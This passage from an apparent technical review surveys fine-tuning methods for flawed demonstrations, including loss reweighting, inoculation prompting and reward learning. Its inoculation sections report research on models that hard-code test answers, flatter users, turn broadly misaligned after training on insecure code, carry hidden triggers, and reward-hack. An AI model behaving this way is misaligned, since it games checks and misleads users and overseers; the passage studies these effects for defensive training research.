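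They also compared DFT with a method by Chongli Qin and Jost Tobias Springenberg that computes its weights with a separate reference model. DFT did better on four of the five models, and the other method did better on the larger Qwen model, where it scored 39.6.

DFT's large gains probably owe little to ignoring wrong demonstrations. In one experiment, the smaller Qwen model was trained on its own solutions after a program had removed those with wrong final answers. Ordinary SFT scored 24.0 and DFT scored 35.4. When the training solutions were written by DeepSeek-R1 and checked in the same way, SFT scored 29.2 and DFT 38.2. Wu and colleagues also found that the tokens to which a DFT-trained model still gave the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which are matters of style.

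Sharpening may explain more of the gap, because the a = 1 loss concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The researchers sampled every benchmark answer at temperature 1, where an SFT model reproduces the full spread of its demonstrations and one bad token can ruin a long solution. Sampling the SFT model at a lower temperature might have closed part of the gap, but the mathematics results do not include that comparison.

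### New knowledge looks like a mistake

A demonstrated token may have a low probability because it is wrong or because it teaches the model something new. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on its support staff's replies so that the model will learn to say that the shop accepts returns for 45 days. The model expects 30 and gives "45" a probability of 0.01, the same as the wrong answer "Sydney" in the earlier example about Australia's capital. With a = 1, each token has a pull of 0.0099, a hundredth of its pull under log loss. No exponent can give the two tokens different weights, because the weight depends only on p.

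Plausible errors, by contrast, can get too much weight. For example, the model may assign a probability of 0.5 to the wrong token in the outdated patent rule from the earlier examples. The a = 1 loss pulls hardest at that probability, about 25 times as hard as on the correct "45".

Weighting tokens individually also doesn't filter out later text that depends on an error. When an annotator builds the rest of a solution on a wrong total, the wrong digit may get little weight, but the model assigns the later steps high probability, so they keep nearly full weight. Similarly, once a response opens by calling a business plan brilliant, further praise is easy to predict and gets a high weight.

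Wu and colleagues encountered the first problem on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT reinforces outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, and they recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

### Strong and weak models

If the main risk is that the model's predictions are wrong, these losses should help most on subjects where the model already has strong prior knowledge. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues tested this by comparing log loss with the a = 1 loss on subjects where their models had different amounts of prior knowledge. They measured this knowledge by the average probability that a model gave to the demonstrated tokens before training.

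In mathematics, where that average was about 0.8, the a = 1 loss performed best on all four models, by margins close to those Wu and colleagues found. Log loss did about as well if it skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, so the benefit comes from leaving out implausible tokens, not from the exact shape of the curve. Training on only the most predictable tenth of the tokens worked better still. Those tokens can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, which again points to sharpening.

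In medicine, where the average was between 0.5 and 0.6, the two losses performed about equally. The researchers always took the most likely token when generating medical answers but sampled at temperature 1 for mathematics, which may explain some of the difference between the two subjects. In programming, a Qwen model scored 77.8 with the a = 1 loss and 74.7 with log loss, a much smaller advantage than in mathematics.

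The a = 1 loss failed on the puzzles about words drawn in text characters, where the average probability was close to zero. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 35.2% of them after training with log loss and none after training with a = 1. Training with a = 1 also lowered the model's score from 44.9 to 10.2 on a measure that gives credit for nearly correct spelling. The best exponent on these puzzles was 0.1, the smallest tested above zero. Log loss also outperformed a = 1 in all seven tested languages with little training data, including Yoruba and Nepali. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 16.1 with log loss, 11.5 with a = 1 and 7.1 before training.

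Results in general instruction-following showed a similar trend with model size. A judge model compared responses from models trained with each loss and preferred those from the a = 1 model 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. Li, Qiu and colleagues write that they changed only model size, but their appendix lists different learning rates and batch sizes for the three models, so the trend is at best weak evidence that size made the difference.

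They also prove, for a simplified model, that the a = 1 loss makes faster initial progress than log loss when the model is strong, and slower progress when it is weak. The strong-model result holds only if the share of wrong demonstrated tokens is above a threshold, a condition that is in the full theorem but not in the main text's summary. If every token is correct, log loss makes faster initial progress for both kinds of model. A developer therefore needs some idea of how noisy the data is, as well as how much the model knows.

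### Weighting whole demonstrations

DFT weights each token separately, so a response that is improbable under the model throughout still counts as a normal example. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, add a second weight for the whole demonstration. They average −log p over its tokens and compare the result with the other demonstrations in the same training batch. Demonstrations at or below the batch average keep their full weight. The weight falls to 0.37 at one standard deviation above the average and to 0.14 at two.

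Because the comparison is relative, the method down-weights some demonstrations in every batch, even if all of them are good. A flaw that affects all the demonstrations equally doesn't change their weights.

The method can also replace demonstrations with the model's own responses. After a warm-up period, it regularly selects the 0.5% of the dataset that has been hardest for the model and replaces about half of those demonstrations. It doesn't check whether the new responses are correct. This worsens the problem of new knowledge, because the method may replace a correct solution beyond the model's ability with a wrong one to which the model assigns high probability.

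For the smaller Qwen maths model, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 31.6 with DFT, 32.3 with the second weight and 33.4 with replacement as well. Starting replacement at the beginning of training lowered the average to 30.7, and dropping the hardest demonstrations gave 30.9. These differences are small, and the averages are unreliable. The five benchmark scores behind the 33.4 actually average 36.7, and two of the other four averages for the new method are also wrong. The SFT and DFT scores match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal place, so Zhou and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of retraining the models.

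### Tests on deliberately corrupted data

Two of these five papers deliberately corrupted training data. Zhang and Sabuncu corrupted image labels, and Li, Qiu and colleagues ran one small experiment with a language model. Kang and Hashimoto used headlines that were already noisy. Wu and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, trained on ordinary datasets and measured accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT resists noise, but only by analogy with an earlier imitation-learning algorithm that gave less weight to actions its policy assigned low probability. None of the five papers corrupted long written responses, which make up most fine-tuning data.

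The language-model experiment used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with about 5,000 for training and 500 for testing. The table shows accuracy after training on the original answers and after training on a copy of the data with some wrong answers.

| Model | Before training | Clean data: log loss | Clean data: a = 1 | Noisy data: log loss | Noisy data: a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
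| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |

The noise did little harm under the a = 1 loss, and both models still scored higher than before training, so they learned from the correct answers while resisting the wrong ones. However, the loss also gave lower accuracy on clean data, by 4.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

The collapse from 95% to 27% under log loss is harder to interpret. With four options per question, 27% is close to guessing. Li, Qiu and colleagues describe the noise as small but do not state how many answers they changed or how they chose the wrong ones. If the errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, the correct answer would remain the most common one until three-quarters of the labels were wrong. In the review-classification experiments described earlier, flipping 20% of the labels lowered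 Qwen2's score by less than four points. The collapse therefore suggests that the noise was heavy, that it followed a pattern, or that training became unstable. Each explanation has different implications for a developer choosing a loss.

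## Marking bad behaviour in the prompt

Instead of giving a suspect response less weight, a developer can change its prompt to call for the flaw. The developer hopes that the model will then show the flaw only when a prompt calls for it.

### Tagging responses by source

An early version of this idea labelled each response with its source. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the responses in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. They put a different label in the prompt for each source, trained one model on all the conversations, and then prompted the trained model with only the GPT-4 label. They called the method conditioned reinforcement-learning fine-tuning (C-RLFT).

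Its objective resembles the one for preference training. Write c for the source label, and π_c for the distribution of responses from that source in the dataset. The reward r_c is 1 for GPT-4 and a lower constant for GPT-3.5:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[r_c\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_c(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

The best policy is proportional to π_c(y|x,c) e^{r_c/β}, and a developer can fit it with weighted SFT:

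$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\,r_c/\beta}\,\log\pi(y\mid x,c;\theta)\big]$$

The researchers gave GPT-4 conversations a weight of 1 and GPT-3.5 conversations a weight of 0.1. There were about ten times as many GPT-3.5 conversations, so the two sources had roughly equal total weight.

The reward doesn't change the best policy for each label. All responses with the same label have the same reward, so the factor e^{r_c/β} cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The best policy under the GPT-4 label is therefore the distribution of GPT-4's responses. The reward weights can still affect a real model, because both labels share its parameters, but the label should matter more.

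The results agree. The table shows the average win rate against older OpenAI models on three chat benchmarks.

| Training data and method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 conversations, ordinary SFT | 42.8 |
| All conversations, ordinary SFT | 52.7 |
| GPT-4 conversations, ordinary SFT | 64.5 |
| All conversations, weights only | 60.5 |
| All conversations, labels only | 74.0 |
| All conversations, labels and weights | 77.3 |

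Adding the GPT-3.5 conversations to the GPT-4 ones lowered the win rate by about 12 points with ordinary SFT, but raised it by about 10 points when the conversations were labelled. The model could apparently learn general conversational skills from the weaker responses without copying their quality. Performance fell substantially when Wang and colleagues used the GPT-3.5 label at test time instead of the GPT-4 one.

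GPT-4 was a judge in these benchmarks and may favour models that write like GPT-4. That bias cannot easily explain the gain over the model trained with SFT on GPT-4's conversations alone, since that model also learned to imitate GPT-4.

### Asking for the flaw

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. Unlike a source label, this request describes what is wrong with the response. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on several kinds of flawed data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently had the same idea and published it the same month, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

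Suppose a programming dataset contains solutions that cheat by hard-coding the answer to the one test in the prompt. The table shows what happens to one such example at each step of the method.

| Stage | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Write a function that counts the vowels in a word. Test: "banana" gives 3. | A function that always returns 3 |
| Training | The same prompt, plus "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | The same function |
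| Use | A new problem and test, without the added sentence | Ideally, a function that works for any input |

The developer can also add an instruction such as "Write a general solution to the problem" to prompts after training. Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with a simpler method that adds such an instruction but leaves the training prompts unchanged.

#### Four kinds of flawed data

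Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned small models on four datasets that each taught a useful skill along with an unwanted behaviour.

| Task | Model | Unwanted behaviour in the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B | Giving high scores to reviews that mention ambiance |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B | Praising the user and agreeing with the user's solution |
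| Replying to opinions on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B | Persuading people with insults |

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour on all four tasks, with little loss of skill. Every training response for the Python problems cheated, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. The researchers suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating responses. All four prompts beat the simpler method, while unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse.

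The restaurant-review test data reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would score badly. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the flawed training data. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. With the Reddit data, four of five prompts made the replies less abusive than the simpler method did. The fifth, an instruction to write a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", did not work.

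#### Small changes in wording

In the maths dataset, the user's proposed solution was always correct, so a model could learn to agree with any solution. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

Prompts that asked for praise also failed. The model praised users with wrong answers less often, but it still told them they were right. Praise and agreement always appeared together in the data, but the prompts asked only for praise.

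Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between this measure and successful inoculation was 0.57 for Mixtral on the Python problems, 0.57 for the maths problems, 0.69 for Reddit and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. These figures include neutral and unrelated instructions, which neither bring out the behaviour nor inoculate well, so they may overstate how well the measure ranks more plausible prompts. On the maths problems, three prompts brought out a lot of agreement but inoculated poorly. The measure works better for ruling out weak prompts, since no prompt that failed to increase agreement before training worked on those problems.

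### Preventing emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues first tried a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish, all in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" in every training prompt. When asked about other subjects without that sentence, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

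They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow bad data to unrelated subjects. They used three datasets: insecure code, cheating on simple tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on any of them made it misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the misaligned answers in every case, and greatly reduced them in GPT-4.1 mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

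However, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the prompt, because the prompt had described malice rather than security holes. This can be useful when the developer wants the narrow behaviour without its spread, but it is only a partial fix for someone trying to clean up a programming dataset.

The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Prompts containing the word "malicious" reduced misaligned answers to close to zero, but "You are evil" was much less effective. A prompt that described code with subtle errors also worked, while a similarly phrased placebo, which said only that users often ask for code, did not.

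### Why a request can weaken learning

Both groups explain the effect by saying that the prompt makes the flawed response less surprising. If the prompt asks for a hard-coded answer, a model that follows instructions already gives such an answer a high probability, so training changes the model less. For example, if the request raises the probability of a flawed token from 0.01 to 0.8, the size of the loss gradient on that token's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.2.

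Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Let t_0 be how often the model shows a behaviour before training with an ordinary prompt, t_s how often it does so with the inoculation prompt, and t* how often the behaviour appears in the demonstrations. After training to the optimum with the inoculation prompt, the rate with an ordinary prompt is

$$t_{\text{after}}=t_0+k\,(t^{*}-t_s)$$

Here k is the share of the change that carries over from the inoculation prompt to an ordinary one. Suppose every demonstration flatters the user, and before training the model flatters 80% of the time when asked to but never otherwise. If k is 1, training with inoculation raises flattery under ordinary prompts to 20%, compared with 100% without inoculation.

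The formula also applies to wanted behaviour, so a good inoculation prompt must bring out the flaw but not the skill. The researchers showed this with GPT-4.1 mini. When the demonstrations were playful and brief, asking for brevity in the training prompts let the model learn playfulness and almost no brevity. When they were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the request had already brought out much of the empathy.

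A low k also reduces the flaw, but it reduces the skill too, because the model ties everything it learns to the training prompt. Any fixed training prompt could cause this, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke that attributes part of inoculation's effect to it. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because unrelated and placebo prompts worked much worse than relevant ones.

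One result fits neither explanation well. The inoculation prompts worked on Qwen 2 even though none of them made it cheat on the Python problems before training, so they could not have made cheating less surprising at the start. The model may have learned during training to connect the request to cheat with the cheating, which would require it to understand the request but not to obey it.

### Harmless prompts that bring the flaw back

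If inoculation teaches a model to misbehave under certain conditions, a prompt that resembles those conditions may bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models looked aligned without a system prompt, the instruction a developer places before a conversation. With other system prompts, they gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time. Some of those prompts were as innocent as "You are a truthful assistant", and they did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

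A second experiment mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all requested an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, four of these models never gave the name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. Inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers excluded from the later tests.

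Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The same prompt had reduced it to zero in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation had created this trigger. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back at a substantial rate, though it means the opposite. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. This result is weaker evidence against inoculation, because the prompt also raised the rate to 69% in models trained without inoculation.

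A different inoculation prompt created a narrower trigger. It asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. After training, the model gave Hitler's name only when the system prompt repeated that request or closely paraphrased it.

Every bad response in the dataset follows the same sentence, and no example shows which changes to that sentence should stop the bad behaviour. A model can therefore fit the data equally well by responding to the sentence's meaning, to a few of its words, or to the presence of any similar instruction.

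Later work supports the finding. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a variant that replaces the description of the flaw with an invented word. Negating the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. Comparing internal activity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the text of the prompts, so it could help developers decide which prompts to test.

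### The model's own responses and reasoning

A model assigns higher probability to its own responses than to another model's, so training on its own responses, called on-policy data, should leave weaker triggers. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues asked models to answer trivia questions wrongly, for example by saying that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. They kept the request in the training prompts and fine-tuned each model on its own answers or on another model's. They also tried insecure code and bad security advice, with training prompts that requested the bad examples for use in a class.

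The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when a trigger was present. The trigger was the exact inoculation prompt for the trivia data and a similar mention of preparing a class for the other data.

| Flawed data | Model | Trained on another model's responses (%) | Trained on its own responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
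| Wrong trivia answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Wrong trivia answers | Qwen3-32B | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Bad security advice | GPT-4.1 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Bad security advice | Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Training on their own responses helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek considerably but made almost no difference to Qwen on trivia, probably because "own" and "another's" are crude categories. A finer test sorted wrong answers from five models into five groups, from most to least probable under the model being trained. After training on the most probable group, the misalignment rate with the trigger present was 0.2% for DeepSeek and 2.7% for Qwen. After training on the fourth group, the rates were 8.7% and 15.8%.

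Few developers with flawed demonstrations can use this remedy directly, because human-written responses are not on-policy. Replacing them with the model's own responses would discard anything the annotators knew that the model did not.

The researchers also tested training responses that include the model's reasoning, which might state that the user wants a wrong answer. DeepSeek's rate under the exact inoculation prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when they removed it from the same responses. They report a larger drop, from 18.4% to 3.1%, but most of it did not come from the reasoning. The 18.4% figure came from a different dataset, whose answers had at most eight words instead of at least 20. For Qwen, the rate with reasoning was 17.0%, no better than without it.

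These differences may help explain why inoculation has worked well in industry. According to a 2025 report by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the company had begun using it to train Claude. That training used the model's own responses and included reasoning. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts of finished responses and used the resulting pairs for SFT, misalignment remained, especially on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Even in reinforcement learning, inoculation protects only partially against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, according to a 2026 finding cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

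### Adding clean examples under ordinary prompts

OpenChat's training data included good responses under the label that the model would receive in use. When every training prompt contains an inoculation request, though, the model gets no examples of how to respond without one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds such examples with a method called stratified inoculation prompting. The method needs a small set of responses that the developer is confident are free of the flaw. It pairs these with varied prompts that don't ask for the flaw, including negated versions of the inoculation prompt. All other responses are paired with the inoculation prompt itself.

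The researchers tested six combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean, but they repeated these to fill a quarter of the training run. In all six cases, when prompts did not request the unwanted trait, the model showed it less often than a model trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, it also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the gain did not come only from repetition.

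The model still showed the unwanted trait more than a model trained entirely on clean data did, averaged over all the prompts that did not request the trait. It also still showed the trait when asked for it.

Putting flawed responses under ordinary prompts substantially increased leakage, whereas inoculating clean responses by mistake had little effect. Inoculation is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example. A very strict filter also does less harm here than when it is used to remove data, because any good examples it rejects, even if there are many, stay in training. The method still depends on few bad examples passing the filter.

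### What the developer has to know

To write an inoculation prompt, a developer needs to know what the flaw is but doesn't need to know which examples contain it. Wichers and colleagues added inoculation prompts to clean data and found no significant loss of performance on any of the four tasks, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general. Filtering requires a decision about every example, so inoculation prompts save work when a known flaw is scattered through a large dataset.

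A vague description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues mixed secure code with insecure code, and put a secret trigger phrase in the user prompts for the insecure examples. A training prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented the phrase from causing misalignment, without anyone having to identify the phrase or the poisoned examples. The method still requires suspecting that a trigger exists, because prompts that did not mention one were much less effective.

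Some flaws are hard to request even when the developer knows about them. In three test cases in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts brought out the unwanted trait only weakly. In the paper's tests on emergent misalignment, prompts also often failed to produce bad advice, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and got the most misalignment by asking the model to play a villainous adviser.

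Inoculation is best suited to systematic errors, which low-temperature sampling and early stopping don't fix. The annotator who forgot to carry in every addition problem made an error that one sentence in the prompt can describe, and a model that already knows how to add could do so correctly once that sentence is removed. Random slips share no description more specific than "sometimes make mistakes". An outdated patent rule is easy to describe, but only for someone who knows that the law has changed.

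Inoculation can also make misuse easier. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of the six models they tested more likely to comply with later requests for the unwanted behaviour. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. Their preliminary experiments on the Python and Reddit data suggest that longer training makes inoculation less effective, perhaps because training gradually changes how the model interprets the added sentence.

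A developer can label demonstrations by source without knowing what is wrong with the bad ones. For the German contract translations, the developer could label each clause with its translator during training, then put the legal translator's label in the prompt when using the model. The file would have to record who translated each clause, and the developer would have to know which translator to trust.

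## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Unlike inoculation prompts and source labels, learning a reward from the demonstrations does not require the developer to know anything about the bad ones. Li and colleagues proposed a version of this approach in 2024.

Developers usually learn a reward from preference data but imitate demonstrations directly. Li and colleagues argue that demonstrations also contain information about what people prefer, and that learning a reward from them can extract more of this information than imitation does.

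Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Most such methods require knowing what each action leads to. In their 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is easy for a language model, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. The developer can generate as many trial responses as they want, so only the reward has to be learned from the demonstrations.

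### The two-level problem

Let r(x, y; θ) be a reward model with parameters θ. For any θ, one policy achieves the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. Call this policy π_θ. Li and colleagues look for the θ whose π_θ makes the demonstrations most likely:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y;\theta)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

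The upper level is the SFT objective, except that the developer can change the policy only by changing the reward. The lower level is the objective used in preference training.

Suppose all the demonstrations answer refund requests politely. A reward for politeness leads to a polite policy, which gives these demonstrations a much higher probability than the curt policy that results from a reward for brevity. The upper level therefore selects the reward for politeness.

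#### From the reward to the policy

The lower level has the same exact solution as preference training. Written out in full for one prompt, it is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y;\theta)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y;\theta)/\beta}$$

Some rearranging shows that any policy π scores

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

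on the lower-level objective. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π_θ, so π_θ is the best policy.

Putting this solution into the upper level gives, for each demonstration,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y;\theta)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

As in preference training, only differences in reward matter, so the reward has to favour the demonstrated response over the alternatives.

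#### The gradient

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. Its gradient is easier to estimate. When the derivative of log Z(x) is taken, each response's reward counts in proportion to that response's probability under π_θ, so samples from π_θ can stand in for the whole sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta)-\nabla_\theta r(x,\tilde y;\theta)\big]$$

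Here ℓ(θ) is the upper-level objective and ỹ is a response the model generated. Each update raises the reward of the demonstrated response and lowers the reward of the generated response.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with a probability of 1/3 under the current model, and every demonstration shows the third. If the developer can adjust each reward separately, the gradient is 2/3 on the third response's reward and −1/3 on each of the others, all divided by β. As the model writes the third response more often, its samples become more like the demonstrations and the two terms come closer to cancelling. When the model writes it 90% of the time, the gradient on its reward is only 0.1/β.

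Contrasting a demonstration with the model's own response resembles training a reward model on preference pairs, except that no judge has compared the two. The method treats the demonstration as better even when the model's own response is better.

Li and colleagues also show that the two-level problem is equivalent to a contest:

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y;\theta)-r(x,\tilde y;\theta)}{\beta}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],\qquad \tilde y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

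A developer can alternate between two steps. One finds the policy whose responses score as highly as possible while staying close to the reference policy. The other changes the reward to widen the gap in score between the demonstrations and those responses. Alternating avoids the computationally demanding second derivatives that two-level problems usually require.

### RFT: a separate reward model

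Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) carries out this alternation. It starts with the demonstrations, a policy and an untrained reward model. The developer also chooses the number of rounds, T, and the number of reward updates in each round, K. A round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a sample of the demonstrations.
2. The developer updates the reward model K times, raising the scores of the demonstrations and lowering those of the policy's responses.
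3. The developer trains the policy on the new reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The result is a fine-tuned policy and a reward model that can score new responses.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues ran only one round, training the reward model on the whole dataset and then the policy on the finished reward. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward model had 1 billion. The demonstrations were the 10,000 chatbot responses that another reward model had scored highest in a larger collection.

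In the three-response example, the gradient shrank because the model's samples came to resemble the demonstrations. This doesn't happen in a single round, because the samples all come from the starting policy. The gradient on the third response's reward therefore stays at 2/3 divided by β throughout training. If nothing bounds the reward, the formula has no maximum, and the learning rate and the length of training determine how large the rewards become. The reward model is also never trained on responses from the policy it helped to train, so it cannot correct a flaw that the policy has learned to exploit.

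### IRFT: a reward inside the policy

Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) does without the separate reward model. Solving the policy formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y;\theta)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two of those responses are compared. As in DPO, a developer can therefore train the policy directly and read its reward from the log-ratio. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model has a reward 0.69β higher than one whose probability is unchanged.

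With this reward, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model drops out because it is fixed. The term for the demonstration is exactly the SFT gradient. The term for the model's own response averages to zero if the response comes from the current model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]=\sum_{\tilde y}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

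IRFT would be SFT with added noise if it used fresh samples and this exact gradient. It differs because of two choices Li and colleagues made when they turned the formula into an algorithm.

Li and colleagues follow DPO and maximise log σ(u) instead of u, where u is the demonstration's log-ratio minus that of the model's own response. This loss multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight of σ(−u). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so u is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. By the time u reaches 3, the weight has fallen to 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where u is still low.

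The other choice was to reuse samples. Because generating text is slow, the model writes a batch of responses and trains on them for K updates before writing more. Two passes through 50,000 demonstrations, with 16 in each update, take 6,250 updates. If the model generates responses T = 5 times, as Li and colleagues recommend, K is 1,250. Between those points the samples come from an older version of the model, so their term no longer averages to zero and pushes the model away from what it used to write, whether or not that was good. When T is 1, IRFT is the same as the first round of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN).

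### Computing cost

The table gives Li and colleagues' estimates for a policy and a reward model of the same size. "Generation" means writing one response to each training prompt.

| Method | Peak memory | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | One model in training | One SFT run |
| RFT | One model in training and one in use | Two SFT runs plus generation |
| IRFT | One model in training | One SFT run plus generation |

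These estimates are somewhat optimistic. PPO also needs a critic, which predicts the reward a partly written response will earn, and Zeng and colleagues note that training the critic takes additional memory. IRFT's loss uses the reference model's probabilities, so IRFT matches SFT's memory use only if the developer computes those probabilities before each stretch of training.

### What the convergence theorem proves

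Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, both algorithms approach a point where the gradient of the two-level objective is zero. The smallest expected squared gradient during training is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{TK}}+\frac{1}{T}$$

When the gradient is zero, small changes to the parameters no longer improve the objective, but the algorithm may not have found the best solution. Even the best solution only makes the demonstrations as likely as possible, whatever their quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what policy their algorithms converge to.

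The theorem guarantees little about RFT as they ran it. With a single round, 1/T equals 1, and more reward training does not reduce it. The proof also assumes that the policy step finds the exact optimum for each reward, which PPO only approximates.

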